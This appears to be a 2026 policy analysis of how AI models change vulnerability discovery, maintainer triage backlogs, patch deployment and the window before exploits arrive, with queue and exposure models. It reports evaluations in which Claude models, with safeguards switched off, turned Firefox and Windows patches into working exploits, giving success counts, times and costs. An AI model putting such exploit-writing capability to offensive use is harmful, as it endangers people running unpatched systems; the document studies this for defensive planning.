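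The Act's first annex requires makers to sell products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", so Sistany's description of the 2027 rules as requirements to have a process is too narrow. The annex also directly affects the decision to release a product. How much it changes that decision will depend on what counts as exploitable, and AI models keep widening that category.

The rule may also discourage companies from looking for flaws, a risk Sistany raises about any duty based on what a company knows. Searching less may be the cheapest way to comply, and a regulator can't easily tell a company that found nothing from one that barely searched. A US directive of June 2026 avoids this problem for federal agencies. They must fix certain flaws within set periods after detecting them, and what they detect is automatically reported to the cybersecurity agency CISA. No comparable record exists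 for software makers.

Large customers could create one through their contracts by asking for coverage at release and the scope of the scan behind it. Under the same directive, US agencies must review their contracts for changes needed to comply, and they could ask then.

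## Repairing what has been found: reports, patches and backlog

Finding a flaw in released software helps users only after someone writes and publishes a fix. In open-source projects this work usually falls to a few maintainers, many of them volunteers. During 2026, people using AI models sent findings to these maintainers much faster than the maintainers could deal with them.

### From a finding to a fix

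An AI scan produces candidates, which are suspected flaws that nobody has checked. Someone has to check which ones are real, remove duplicates and rate the severity of the rest, which security staff call triage. Once a flaw is reported, the maintainers write a patch, test it and carry it over to any older versions they still support.

AI has made it much easier to show that a fault exists, because models often supply a reproducer, a small test that triggers the fault. According to Stenberg, the 45 claims that Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent curl in one email came with reproducers and, in many cases, a suggested patch. Deciding whether a fault is a vulnerability is harder, since that depends on what an attacker could control and what the project promises its users. Most of the 45 turned out to be ordinary bugs. CyberScoop reports that Grant Bourzikas, Cloudflare's security chief, says AI scanners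 tend to give users the flaws they ask for even when there are none. People then have to follow up reports full of speculation.

This checking can cost far more than the search. Stenberg cites an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in staff time, not including any fixes.

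Duplicate reports waste time even when only one company is searching. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that in November the company lowered its count of reported flaws, partly because many duplicated its other findings.

Severity ratings should tell maintainers what to fix first, but the models' ratings have been unreliable. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. When about nine in ten flaws get such a rating, it does little to help maintainers prioritize. By contrast, OSS Scanner rated 44 of its 45 findings in curl low and the other medium.

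Stenberg says that assessing a report takes hours to days, but that the fix is usually quick once the maintainers have confirmed the flaw. Suppose they receive nine reports for every flaw they confirm, as curl did from OSS Scanner, and spend four hours assessing each report and four hours on each fix. Each repaired flaw then takes 40 hours of work, 36 of them on assessment. An AI model that wrote perfect patches with no human work would save 4 of those hours, while one that halved assessment time would save 18.

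### Project Glasswing's figures

Few findings had made it through all these steps by 22 May 2026, according to Anthropic's count. Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source code. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those it rated high or critical and judged 90.6% to be real. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

Anthropic gave three reasons why the last number was low. Many maintainers were still within the usual 90 days, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and a shortage of capacity accounted for the rest. Some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly. High and critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably counts only patched flaws and so leaves out the slowest cases.

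If the 90-day window were the main reason, most of the patches should have arrived by the autumn. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the May totals for flaws of every severity, and the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains gives the same totals for November:

| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
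| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Flaws reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled from 6% in May to 12% in November. By November, the 90-day deadline had passed for everything Anthropic had reported by May. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, about 60% of the early reports still had no patch. The deadline therefore explains only part of the low patched share in May.

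Maintainers also patched flaws at a steady rate. Garrity saw 421 patches on the dashboard in early September, which works out to roughly 100 a month both before and after that date. Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month over the whole period.

Some of the 4,458 will be false alarms or ordinary bugs, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports straight to maintainers without outside review, sometimes at the maintainers' request. The table also leaves out a second backlog. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 findings had reached maintainers after outside review. Some of the difference is duplicates, but the rest includes many confirmed flaws that Anthropic says it has not had the capacity to report.

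VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower count of 217 flaws fixed, only 15 of them since September. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) traces the discrepancy to two measures. Anthropic's public ledger marks 217 entries as fixed, while maintainers have released fixes for 629 reported flaws. The larger number is the better measure of repair. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has a stronger case for doubting Anthropic's current claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are valid. That figure covers only about 17% of the candidates, and it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

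### What maintainers report

In September 2025 the curl project was getting three or four security reports a week (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). Seven experienced maintainers handled them, and someone usually replied within an hour. A wave in October 2026 brought about ten a day (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week October 24, 2026*), roughly twenty times the earlier rate. At four hours per report, assessing them would take seven people working full time.

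In response, the curl project has asked people since 26 October to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, and it handles only high and critical ones in private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains that over 90% of past submissions could quickly be recognised as below high severity, and that anyone can help to assess a public report. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, wants other projects to do something similar.

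Separating serious flaws from the rest matters more than the total number of reports. Earlier that month, the curl maintainers brought a release forward by a few weeks because of one report of a high-severity flaw. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, says the release also fixed 21 less serious ones. The maintainers were right to speed up the fix for the dangerous flaw, but they could do so only because someone had read and understood the report.

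Many other projects are overloaded too. In his October talk, Stenberg named 28, including the Linux kernel, Python and Firefox. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson, the Open Source Security Foundation's chief technology officer, estimates that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week. By March some were getting hundreds at once. Many of the senders couldn't answer questions about the flaws.

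In November, GitHub and its owner Microsoft published a pilot that tested whether better reports would help. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how the two companies reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects. According to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft model did the first scan and GitHub's security staff removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then verified each remaining flaw by hand and worked out a fix before they contacted the maintainers.

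By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 (56%), compared with 12% for Glasswing's reports. An ImageMagick maintainer said that just reading and understanding a report had normally taken 30 minutes to an hour, and that the verified reports made the work much more efficient. The comparison somewhat overstates the pilot's advantage, because all six projects came from a list that GitHub already funds. The method is also slow. The researchers spent about two days on each project, so working through the 680 projects that Anthropic has reported to, one at a time, would take them more than five years.

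Outside funding has started to arrive. The Atlantic Council notes $12.5 million in grants from seven technology companies in March to help maintainers sort the reports they receive and fix the flaws. In August, Anthropic added $35 million in credits for open-source security, which TNW (2026) says will go partly to patching. These credits pay for the use of AI models, but maintainers' time is scarcer.

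### The backlog as a queue

Faghani treats the backlog as a queue with limited service:

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = a - r$$

Here $B$ is the number of confirmed flaws without a fix, $a$ is the number confirmed each month, and $r$ is the number repaired each month, which can't exceed the maintainers' capacity. The backlog grows whenever $a$ is larger than that capacity.

Take the earlier program with 1,000 latent flaws, where developers add 10 a month and a new model lets defenders find 10% of the remaining flaws each month instead of 1%. Suppose that defenders confirm every find at once and that maintainers can repair 30 a month. After $t$ months, the backlog is

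$$B(t) = 900\left(1-e^{-0.1t}\right) - 20t.$$

Discoveries start at about 100 a month, so the backlog initially grows by about 70 a month. As latent flaws become scarcer, discoveries fall to 30 a month around month 15. The backlog peaks then at about 400 and clears around month 44.

| New flaws per month | Repairs per month | Largest backlog | Backlog clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | About 400, in month 15 | Month 44 |
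| 10 | 60 | About 106, in month 6 | Month 13 |
| 20 | 30 | About 490, in month 21 | Month 80 |
| 60 | 30 | Grows without limit | Never |

Doubling the repair capacity cuts the wait by much more than half. Surprisingly few new flaws can prolong the backlog for years. If 30 or more arrive each month, the backlog never clears, because in the long run defenders find flaws as fast as developers add them.

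A large backlog doesn't mean that the software has become less safe. In the first row of the table, maintainers repair 30 flaws a month while developers add 10, so the total number of unfixed flaws, known and unknown, falls by 20 a month. By the time the backlog peaks, the total has fallen from 1,000 to 700. If maintainers can repair only 10 a month, the total stays at 1,000, and the extra searching only makes as many as 900 latent flaws known.

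Faghani's simulations of company networks also suggest that risk can fall much less than the backlog does. With the barriers between systems unchanged, doubling repair capacity cut the average backlog by about 61% but the damage from intrusions by only about 25%. Because the data are synthetic, the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

### When a known flaw is more dangerous than an unknown one

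Suppose that a known, unfixed flaw is $k$ times as dangerous as a latent one. In month 15 of the example, the program has 300 latent flaws and 400 known ones. The danger is lower than at the start if

$$300 + 400k < 1{,}000, \quad \text{that is,} \quad k < 1.75.$$

For the better search to lower risk, $k$ has to be below about 1.3 in the first month, when maintainers have repaired very little, and below about 3.4 by month 30. If $k$ is 1.5, the better search raises risk for about the first nine months and lowers it after that.

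Privately telling a maintainer about a flaw doesn't make an attacker more likely to find it, so $k$ could be close to 1. It could even be lower, because people who know about a flaw can switch off the affected feature or watch for attacks. But a long backlog makes it hard to keep $k$ low.

One reason is the disclosure deadline. Maintainers who repair 30 flaws a month in order of arrival can't fix a new one within 90 days if more than 90 are ahead of it. In the example, the backlog reaches that size after about six weeks, and the wait peaks at 13 months. The finder must then either publish flaws that have no fix or extend the deadline, which leaves users exposed for longer and gives more people time to leak or steal the list.

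Overload can also make triage worse. Faghani assumes that once reports exceed triage capacity, maintainers get worse at putting the dangerous ones first, and represents this as

$$Q = \frac{1}{1+\gamma(L-1)}$$

where $Q$ is the quality of triage, $L$ is the number of reports divided by the number that staff can handle, and $\gamma$ is how sensitive they are to overload. If $\gamma$ is 1 and twice as many reports arrive as staff can handle, $Q$ falls to a half, and the exposure from each flaw in the backlog doubles. Nobody has measured $\gamma$, but curl's maintainers clearly feared something of this kind when they moved minor reports out of their private queue.

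Flaws in a backlog are also easier to find than the average latent flaw, since someone has already found them. Garrity identified 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In an OpenSSL case that VulnCheck describes, AISLE found the flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. An attacker with a similar model could also have found it before Anthropic reported it. This is a good reason to report and fix flaws quickly, but not to search less, because attackers could find them whether or not defenders search.

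A severe flaw is most dangerous when it is public and has no fix. Publishing a low-severity flaw in curl, by contrast, gives attackers little they can use and frees the maintainers' time for more serious flaws.

### Patches written by AI

If AI models could write reliable patches, maintainers could repair more flaws each month. Keith Hoodlet, who heads a research lab at the password-manager company 1Password, described a test of AI-written patches to Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*. Academic studies often use flaws that are six to eighteen months old, so the models may have seen the official fixes in training. Hoodlet's team therefore chose six very severe flaws that were less than two months old when the project began in May. About half of the patches looked like fixes but didn't work, and the team called these "fix-like artifacts".

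Six flaws are too few to give a general failure rate, and the team chose them for their severity. The result is still worrying because a patch that only looks right can be worse than none. Maintainers close the report, users believe they are safe, and the published change shows attackers where to look. Suppose that half of 100 AI-written patches are wrong, and that reviewers accept all the good ones and catch 90% of the bad ones. Of the 55 patches they accept, 5 leave the flaw open, or one in eleven.

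Some evidence points the other way. Claude Security's customers patched their own code quickly, which shows that developers are willing to accept AI-written fixes in large numbers. OSS Scanner now suggests patches with many of its findings. Developers can also rerun a reproducer as a basic automatic check of whether a patch has removed the fault, although the patch may block that one test and miss other ways to trigger the same mistake.

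None of this shows how often the accepted patches work. A better test would give successive models the same kind of fresh flaws and try to break their fixes. Repair has probably improved along with the models' other programming skills, but for now the evidence supports using AI to draft patches and people to approve them. TNW reports that a scanning service Anthropic announced in August requires people to approve the patches its AI drafts.

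More patches also mean more reviewing. Stenberg has seen a steep rise in proposed changes to curl made with AI help, and suspects that some contributors don't understand what they are submitting. The project now limits each contributor to two open proposals at a time.

### Fixes that never reach a release

Developers usually write a fix in the main copy of a program's code, where they are working on the next version. Someone must then copy the fix into each released version that the project still supports, a step called backporting. Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, said in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) that many well-known open-source projects skip this step. These projects had fixed serious flaws in the main copy, but the latest release, which people use, was still vulnerable.

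According to Nisimi, the maintainers mostly knew they were fixing a security flaw. Backporting is largely manual, and only the maintainers know which versions they still support. Small teams tend to put new features first. Some had set up an automatic process that they never used or that didn't work properly.

These gaps are unusually easy to exploit because the fix is public, and its description often names the security advisory it belongs to. An attacker only has to notice that a release lacks the fix. Nisimi says a broad scan gave results "in the thousands". This is a spoken remark rather than a checked count, and some of the missing fixes may not matter in the released version. But anyone, including attackers, can now run such a scan.

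The GitHub pilot may have had a milder form of the same problem. Maintainers had fixed 55 flaws by mid-November, but only 14 of the fixes were in an official release. If the other 41 were already in the projects' public code, attackers could read them before users could install them.

Missing backports should be among the easiest flaws in any backlog to repair. The maintainers have already assessed the flaw and written a fix, so they only need to adapt it to the older code, test it and publish a release. AI models can help find the gaps and adapt the fixes. Attackers can find the same gaps by comparing public code, so a project with limited time would do well to close them before starting on another batch of minor reports.

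## From published patch to working exploit: the exposure window

Because a patch reveals the flaw it fixes, its release starts a race between users installing it and attackers writing an exploit.

### What a patch gives away

Once a patch is public, attackers can compare the old version of the program with the new one, which makes the flaw much easier to find. How soon attacks can begin then depends largely on the time and cost of writing an exploit. Writing one used to take weeks. The WannaCry worm of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant fix (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, 2026). Of 25 n-days (vulnerabilities that already have a patch) that the security firm Mandiant analysed in 2020, 16 took a month or more to exploit, which gave careful users time to patch.

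Attackers also have far more patches to work from than before. Software makers and researchers disclosed 5,045 flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to Google figures (Greig 2026, *Google*). Each flaw is a possible n-day, so defenders who find more flaws also give attackers more to exploit.

When exploits cost less to write, more flaws are worth exploiting. Suppose an attacker gains $50 on average from each system it breaks into. An exploit that costs $50,000 to write pays for itself after 1,000 systems, while one that costs $2,000 pays for itself after 40. At the lower cost, programs with only a few hundred users become worth attacking.

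Attackers may not need the patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public fix "just by knowing roughly what it was about". Open-source projects often put a flaw under embargo, which means the people preparing the fix agree to keep quiet until it is ready. Embargoes work only if a stray hint doesn't help outsiders much. The developer's account is one person's experience with one flaw, but it suggests that the exposure window can open before users have a patch to install.

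### The race as it stood in 2022

In the paper that contains their discovery model, Lohn and Jackson also model this race, using three delays that earlier researchers had measured.

The first is patch development. About 78% of flaws already have a patch when they become public. For the other 22%, the share with a patch $t$ days after disclosure is

$$1-e^{-(t/18.2)^{0.57}},$$

so half have one within about ten days, while some wait for months.

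The second delay, patch deployment, is longer. The share of systems that have a patch $t$ days after it becomes available is

$$1-e^{-t/144},$$

which reaches half after about 100 days.

The third is exploit development. Lohn and Jackson fitted a curve to a public database of exploits and found that it also roughly matched the record of a private exploit developer. The share of flaws with a working exploit after $t$ days is

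$$0.135\,t^{0.349}\,e^{-0.00079t}.$$

This gives about 26% after a week and half after 50 days.

A system is exploitable on a given day if it is still unpatched and an exploit exists, so the exploitable share is the share of flaws with exploits multiplied by the share of systems still unpatched. It peaks at 41% on day 55, when about 52% of flaws have exploits and about 78% of systems are unpatched. After a year, 79% of flaws have exploits, but only about 11% of systems remain unpatched, so the exploitable share is down to 8.5%.

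These figures cover only the 22% of flaws that became public before a patch existed. For a flaw with a patch ready on the first day, the same equations give a lower peak of about 36%, around day 45. The exploit curve reaches at most about 80% of flaws, whereas Mosk found public evidence of attacks on about 1%. The model therefore fits flaws that someone writes exploits for, and it estimates how many systems attackers could break into rather than how many they actually do.

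### When exploits and patches take no time to write

Suppose AI makes both exploit writing and patch writing instant. Every system is then exploitable on the day of disclosure, and only installation can change that. On day 100 the exposed share is

$$e^{-100/144} \approx 50\%,$$

compared with about 37% in the baseline. If only exploit writing were instant, it would be about 60%. Instant patches thus undo less than half of the damage that instant exploits do.

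Faster installation has a much larger effect. If users also installed patches five times as fast, the share on day 100 would be $e^{-500/144}$, or about 3%.

Lohn and Jackson's policy brief also estimates the effect of installing patches faster when exploits and patches take as long to develop as before. They write that this would decrease the number of exposed computers on day 100 "by 400 percent", which is impossible because a number of computers can't fall by more than 100%. Their equations give a drop from about 37% to about 10%, so they probably meant that exposure would be roughly four times lower. The same error affects their description of the 20% reduction from instant patch writing as "twenty times less". A fall from 37% to 10% is a reduction of about 73%, which is less than four times the 20% reduction. The corrected figures still support their recommendation to put patch deployment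 ahead of patch writing.

Faster exploits do not affect everyone equally. If systems receive a patch after $m$ days on average, and the exploit appears $x$ days after the patch, the average system is exposed for

$$\int_x^\infty e^{-t/m}\,dt = m\,e^{-x/m}$$

days:

| Average delay in patching | Days exposed if the exploit takes 30 days | Days exposed if the exploit is immediate |
|---|---|---|
| 144 days | 117 | 144 |
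| 29 days | 10 | 29 |
| 7 days | 0.1 | 7 |

Slow patchers were already badly exposed to n-days, and their exposure is now about a quarter greater. People who patched within a week or so used to be almost completely safe, because attackers needed a month to write an exploit. Instant exploits remove most of that safety, though fast patchers are still far less exposed than slow ones.

### How soon exploits arrive now

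Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic gave several Claude models, with the products' safeguards switched off, recent security patches and counted how many the models could turn into working exploits.

The first set was 18 patches for the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview used 14 of them to trigger the underlying flaw, 13 within 40 minutes. It then wrote full exploits for eight, the first in just under an hour and the last after roughly 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, which was publicly available, wrote two. Firefox should be close to the best case for defenders because it updates itself, but Mozilla's fixes usually appear in its public source code before users receive them. The median gap for these patches was 19 days, during which users could not yet install the fix.

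The second set was 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the patched flaws within six hours, for about $2,200, and wrote eight exploits that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. The exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. No other model completed an exploit. Xiao and colleagues compare this with Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service for managing updates, which typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices and forces a restart only on day 11.

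| Patches for | Tested | Flaw triggered | Full exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 18 | 14 | 8 |
| Windows | 21 | 18 | 8 |

Neither kind of exploit is a complete attack. The Firefox exploits targeted one component running outside the browser, and the Windows ones assume the attacker already has an account on the machine. Xiao and colleagues also claim more than their results support when they say that a lone operator can turn "a month's worth of patches" into exploits in an afternoon. The model succeeded with fewer than half of the patches, and the Firefox exploits took longer than an afternoon. But they ran each task only three times, and developers have released stronger models since June, so the success rate is probably higher now.

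Records of real attacks also show short delays. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports data from the security company Rapid7 for the third quarter of 2026, when 71% of exploitation began within a week of disclosure. On the 2022 curve, only about a third of the flaws that ever get an exploit have one by then. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because attackers choose the most attractive flaws and some attacks begin before disclosure, but the choice of sample alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

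Google's analysts saw one group of attackers exploit a flaw in BeyondTrust, a remote-access product, within four days of its disclosure in February 2026, and five more groups within seven. The analysts attribute the year's rise in exploitation to faster use of dangerous flaws rather than to a surge in new zero-days. They think attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse patches and announcements than to search for their own flaws. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi et al., 2026) cites a September campaign against the print-management software PaperCut in which hundreds of AI agents took under four hours to achieve the first real break-in.

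### How soon users patch

Verizon's yearly report on data breaches has the best-known figures on how quickly organisations patch. Among more than 13,000 organisations, the share of known exploited vulnerabilities fully fixed fell to 26% in 2025, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. The period studied ended in October 2025, which Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes was before the surge in AI vulnerability research. So AI didn't cause the slowdown, but organisations were already falling behind when the extra patches of 2026 arrived.

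The security company Qualys, which supplied the patching data, attributes slower patching to the volume of work. It counts each flaw on each machine as a separate case. 35% of cases were still open 28 days after the flaw entered CISA's KEV catalogue, up from 27% a year earlier, and 9% looked likely to stay open indefinitely. Abbasi (2026) writes in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that organisations closed more cases than ever before, but that the total had grown 7.7-fold in four years, to 527 million. Some of that growth may reflect more customers or a longer catalogue. The median organisation had 16 known exploited vulnerabilities to fix in 2025, up from 11, a much smaller increase. Abbasi recommends automated patching, and Qualys sells software that does this.

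Although 65% of these cases were closed within a month, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws, probably because a full fix requires patching every affected machine. If a company has 100 machines and each has an independent 99% chance of getting the patch, the chance that all of them get it is about 37%, and one unpatched machine may be enough for an attacker.

*Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a newer estimate from the ratings company Moody's, which puts the median time to patch a known exploited vulnerability at 87 days. That is twice Verizon's figure, though the two companies may have studied different organisations or measured from different starting points.

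Putting these medians into Lohn and Jackson's deployment curve, with instant exploits and a patch on the first day, gives a rough update of their result:

| Patching speed | Half patched after | Exposed on day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lohn and Jackson's baseline | 100 days | 50% |
| Moody's, 2026 | 87 days | 45% |
| Verizon, 2025 | 43 days | 20% |
| Verizon, 2024 | 32 days | 11% |
| Five times the baseline speed | 20 days | 3% |

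The lower figures are too optimistic. Verizon's median presumably covers only the flaws that organisations fixed, and the curve falls towards zero, whereas Qualys found that 9% of cases remain unfixed. The figures also cover only flaws that attackers are known to use. Organisations probably take longer to fix other flaws, which matter more now that exploits are cheap.

### When both sides speed up

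Lohn and Jackson's model has a fixed number of systems and ignores how many attackers are interested in a flaw. In Cosandal and colleagues' model, the number of attackers can grow, because those already working on a flaw draw in others, for instance by sharing tools, until somebody patches it. Their measure of risk is the expected number of times attackers exploit the flaw before then.

Two things have to happen before a flaw is gone. Defenders must discover it, at rate $\delta_d$, and it must then pass through a queue for patching. If new flaws arrive at rate $\gamma$ and the defenders can patch at rate $\mu$, their spare capacity is $\mu-\gamma$, and this determines how fast a flaw gets through the queue. Meanwhile each attacker draws in others at rate $\lambda$, and exploits the flaw and leaves at rate $\theta$, so the group grows at rate $\kappa=\lambda-\theta$. The expected number of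 exploits is finite only if

$$\kappa < \min(\delta_d,\ \mu-\gamma).$$

After $t$ days, the number of attackers grows roughly as $e^{\kappa t}$, while the chance that the flaw is still open shrinks roughly as $e^{-rt}$, where $r$ is the slower of the two defensive rates. If $\kappa$ is larger than $r$, the few flaws that stay open for a very long time collect so many attackers that the average number per flaw grows without limit. Extra patchers don't help if discovery is the slower step, and faster discovery doesn't help if patching is. For a fixed total of $\delta_d$ and $\mu$, the best split makes the discovery rate equal to the spare patching capacity.

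Cosandal and colleagues then ask what happens if AI doubles the abilities of both sides. The first two rows below are their results, and the other two come from applying their formula to different assumptions.

| What doubles | Attacker growth | Discovery | Spare patching capacity | Expected exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| Arrival of attackers, discovery, patching | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | Unlimited |
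| The same, plus how fast each attacker exploits and leaves | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | About 7 |
| Every rate, including new flaws | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 34 |

In the second row, attacker growth more than triples because AI doubles the rate at which attackers arrive but not the rate at which they leave. Discovery only doubles, so it falls behind. This result depends heavily on the assumption that attackers leave at the same rate. AI plausibly makes each attacker finish sooner too. If it does so by the same factor, as in the third row, the expected number of exploits is about four-fifths lower than in the second. Doubling every rate makes events happen twice as fast but doesn't change the total.

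So equal improvements need not cancel out, but the model doesn't show which side they favour. "Unlimited" shouldn't be read literally, because the numbers of attackers and targets are finite. If the model is changed so that interest in a flaw fades with time, the expected number of exploits always stays finite. A more robust lesson is that flaws left open unusually long can account for much of the total harm, even if most organisations patch quickly.

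### Devices and organisations that stay behind

Industrial, medical and household devices often go without updates. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to fixed maintenance dates, guarantees of uninterrupted service and built-in software that only the manufacturer can update.

For a device that will run unpatched for another ten years, an exploit that arrives a month earlier makes little difference. Whether anyone writes one at all matters more, and that depends on how much it costs to write. Many obscure devices were once protected because exploits for them were too expensive to develop.

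A discovery that helps everybody else can hurt these users. Suppose attackers had a 30% chance of finding a flaw by themselves. A defender finds it first, and the maker publishes a fix, which 91% of systems install before any attack and 9% never install. If attackers always exploit the published flaw, the risk falls from 30% to zero for the first group and rises from 30% to 100% for the second. The average risk across all systems falls from 30% to 9%. On these assumptions, publishing the fix lowers average risk whenever the share of systems that never get it is smaller than the chance that attackers would have found the flaw anyway. This condition is easy to meet for a browser but may not be for an old industrial controller, where Rescorla's doubts about disclosure still have some force.

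Organisations with few staff are in a similar position, even when a working patch exists. Murphy and Stone's "trailing-edge organizations" may have one person who looks after the computers alongside other duties. Sixteen urgent flaws a year is about one every three weeks, and each may affect many machines, on top of the ordinary updates. Abbasi describes a minority of organisations that do better by patching likely targets before CISA lists them. But this takes people who can judge which flaws are likely targets, and even among Qualys's customers only 12% of cases were closed before listing in 2025, down from 17%.

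Updates that need no decision from such organisations help them most. Mozilla now ships Firefox's small releases roughly weekly instead of monthly, and Microsoft can install some Windows fixes without a restart. A small business can also rent software that the provider runs and patches, which moves the work to someone with the staff to do it.

### The cost of patching in a hurry

Administrators often have good reason to delay patching. A patch can break the system it is meant to protect, and Lohn and Jackson note that an unreliable patch can be as bad as an attack. They add that some organisations can't tolerate the downtime an update requires.

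An organisation deciding whether to test a patch before installing it has to weigh the risk of an outage against the risk of an attack during testing. Suppose a new patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage that costs $50,000, and a week of testing would cut this to 0.5%. Testing then saves $750 on average. If an attack would cost $500,000 and has a 0.1% chance of happening in that week, the delay costs $500 on average, so testing is better. If faster exploit writing raises that chance to 0.3%, the delay costs $1,500, so installing the patch at once is better. Faster exploit writing should therefore lead organisations to accept more outages. Better automatic testing, or installing each patch on a few unimportant machines first, would let them shorten the wait without accepting more outages.

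It also makes sense to hurry only where the danger is greatest. The US government moved in this direction on 10 June 2026, when CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04. It orders federal civilian agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer lower-risk ones. Earlier rules had treated all known exploited vulnerabilities alike, according to the security company Tenable, while the new ones sort flaws into 16 tiers by four criteria:

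- whether the affected system is exposed to outsiders
- whether there is evidence that attackers have used the flaw
- whether attackers can automate its use
- how much control it gives them

Federal civilian agencies have three days to fix the most serious vulnerabilities, those that meet all four criteria (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). Deadlines across all tiers range from 3 to 60 days, and agencies must also keep track of every system they own that outsiders can reach (Inside Privacy, *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*). The new deadlines apply from 7 December 2026, after a 180-day preparation period.

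Three days is much shorter than Verizon's 43, but the fastest AI-written exploits take even less time. The directive partly allows for this by requiring agencies, in the three-day cases, to also check whether someone has already broken in, which a patch alone would not reveal or undo.

Two of the criteria may become less useful. Evidence that a flaw is being exploited appears only after the first victims, which may be too late for many others when an attack can follow a patch within hours. More flaws will also count as automatable as AI improves. The top tier could then grow until agencies can't meet its deadline, unless CISA tightens the definition.

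### Protection that doesn't wait for a patch

Some defences work even before anyone has found or patched the flaw. The simplest is to keep outsiders from reaching the system. An unpatched controller on an isolated network is much harder to attack than the same controller on the internet, and isolation is often the only option for devices that can't take updates. Administrators can also switch off a vulnerable feature until they have tested the fix. Products that must face the internet are harder to protect. Security appliances and devices at the edge of company networks accounted for 14% of the flaws that Google saw attackers exploit between January and August.

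Makers can build other protections into the software. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting critical components in memory-safe languages and adding safeguards in the operating system or processor that make whole classes of exploit fail. In their Windows results, Mythos Preview could trigger 18 flaws but could take full control through only eight, in large part because of the system's built-in protections. These protections still stopped or delayed many attacks, but they may not hold against stronger models, since OpenAI's experts later watched GPT-6 Astra take control of a hardened operating system.

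Even partial protection is valuable to users who patch slowly. The user in the earlier table who patches after 144 days on average and faces immediate exploits is exposed for an average of 144 days per flaw. A safeguard that defeats half of all exploits cuts that expected exposure to 72 days, with no new work for each flaw. To get the same reduction by patching, this user would have to install every update twice as fast.

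### What defenders can do with exploits

Defenders can also use exploits to prove that a flaw is real, test whether a fix works, and help decide what to patch first. Microsoft publishes a rating of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw it fixes. It had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's study as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14, and for one rated unlikely it wrote an exploit that gave full control. Triggering a flaw is well short of exploiting it, so the ratings weren't necessarily wrong about the other 12. But Xiao and colleagues are right that Microsoft calibrated the ratings to human attackers, and administrators who postponed all 14 patches would have left at least one serious hole open.

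Microsoft could run the same test on every monthly batch before release and base its ratings on the results. At the study's prices, this would cost tens of thousands of dollars a month, a trivial sum for Microsoft, and would spare thousands of customers from each having to guess. An organisation can get a more specific answer by testing exploits against copies of its own systems, because a dangerous flaw may be unreachable in its setup.

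A successful exploit is a good reason to patch at once, but failing to write one doesn't justify waiting as strongly. Mythos Preview failed to write full exploits for 13 of the Windows flaws in three attempts each, and a better model or a more patient attacker might succeed with some of them. The tests also have to finish before attackers write their own exploits. A software maker can run them before it publishes the patch, but its customers can start only once the patch is public, when attackers can start too.

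## Who gets the model first: release, staged access and open weights

If defenders got each new AI model before attackers did, they would have more time for such tests and for every other step between finding a flaw and installing its patch. Whether they get it first depends largely on how the developer releases it.

### Four ways to handle a new model

A developer can withhold a model, give it to vetted defenders first, release it to everyone with restrictions on cyber use, or publish its weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's permission. The table shows whether each group ends up with the new model's cyber abilities or only those of the previous one:

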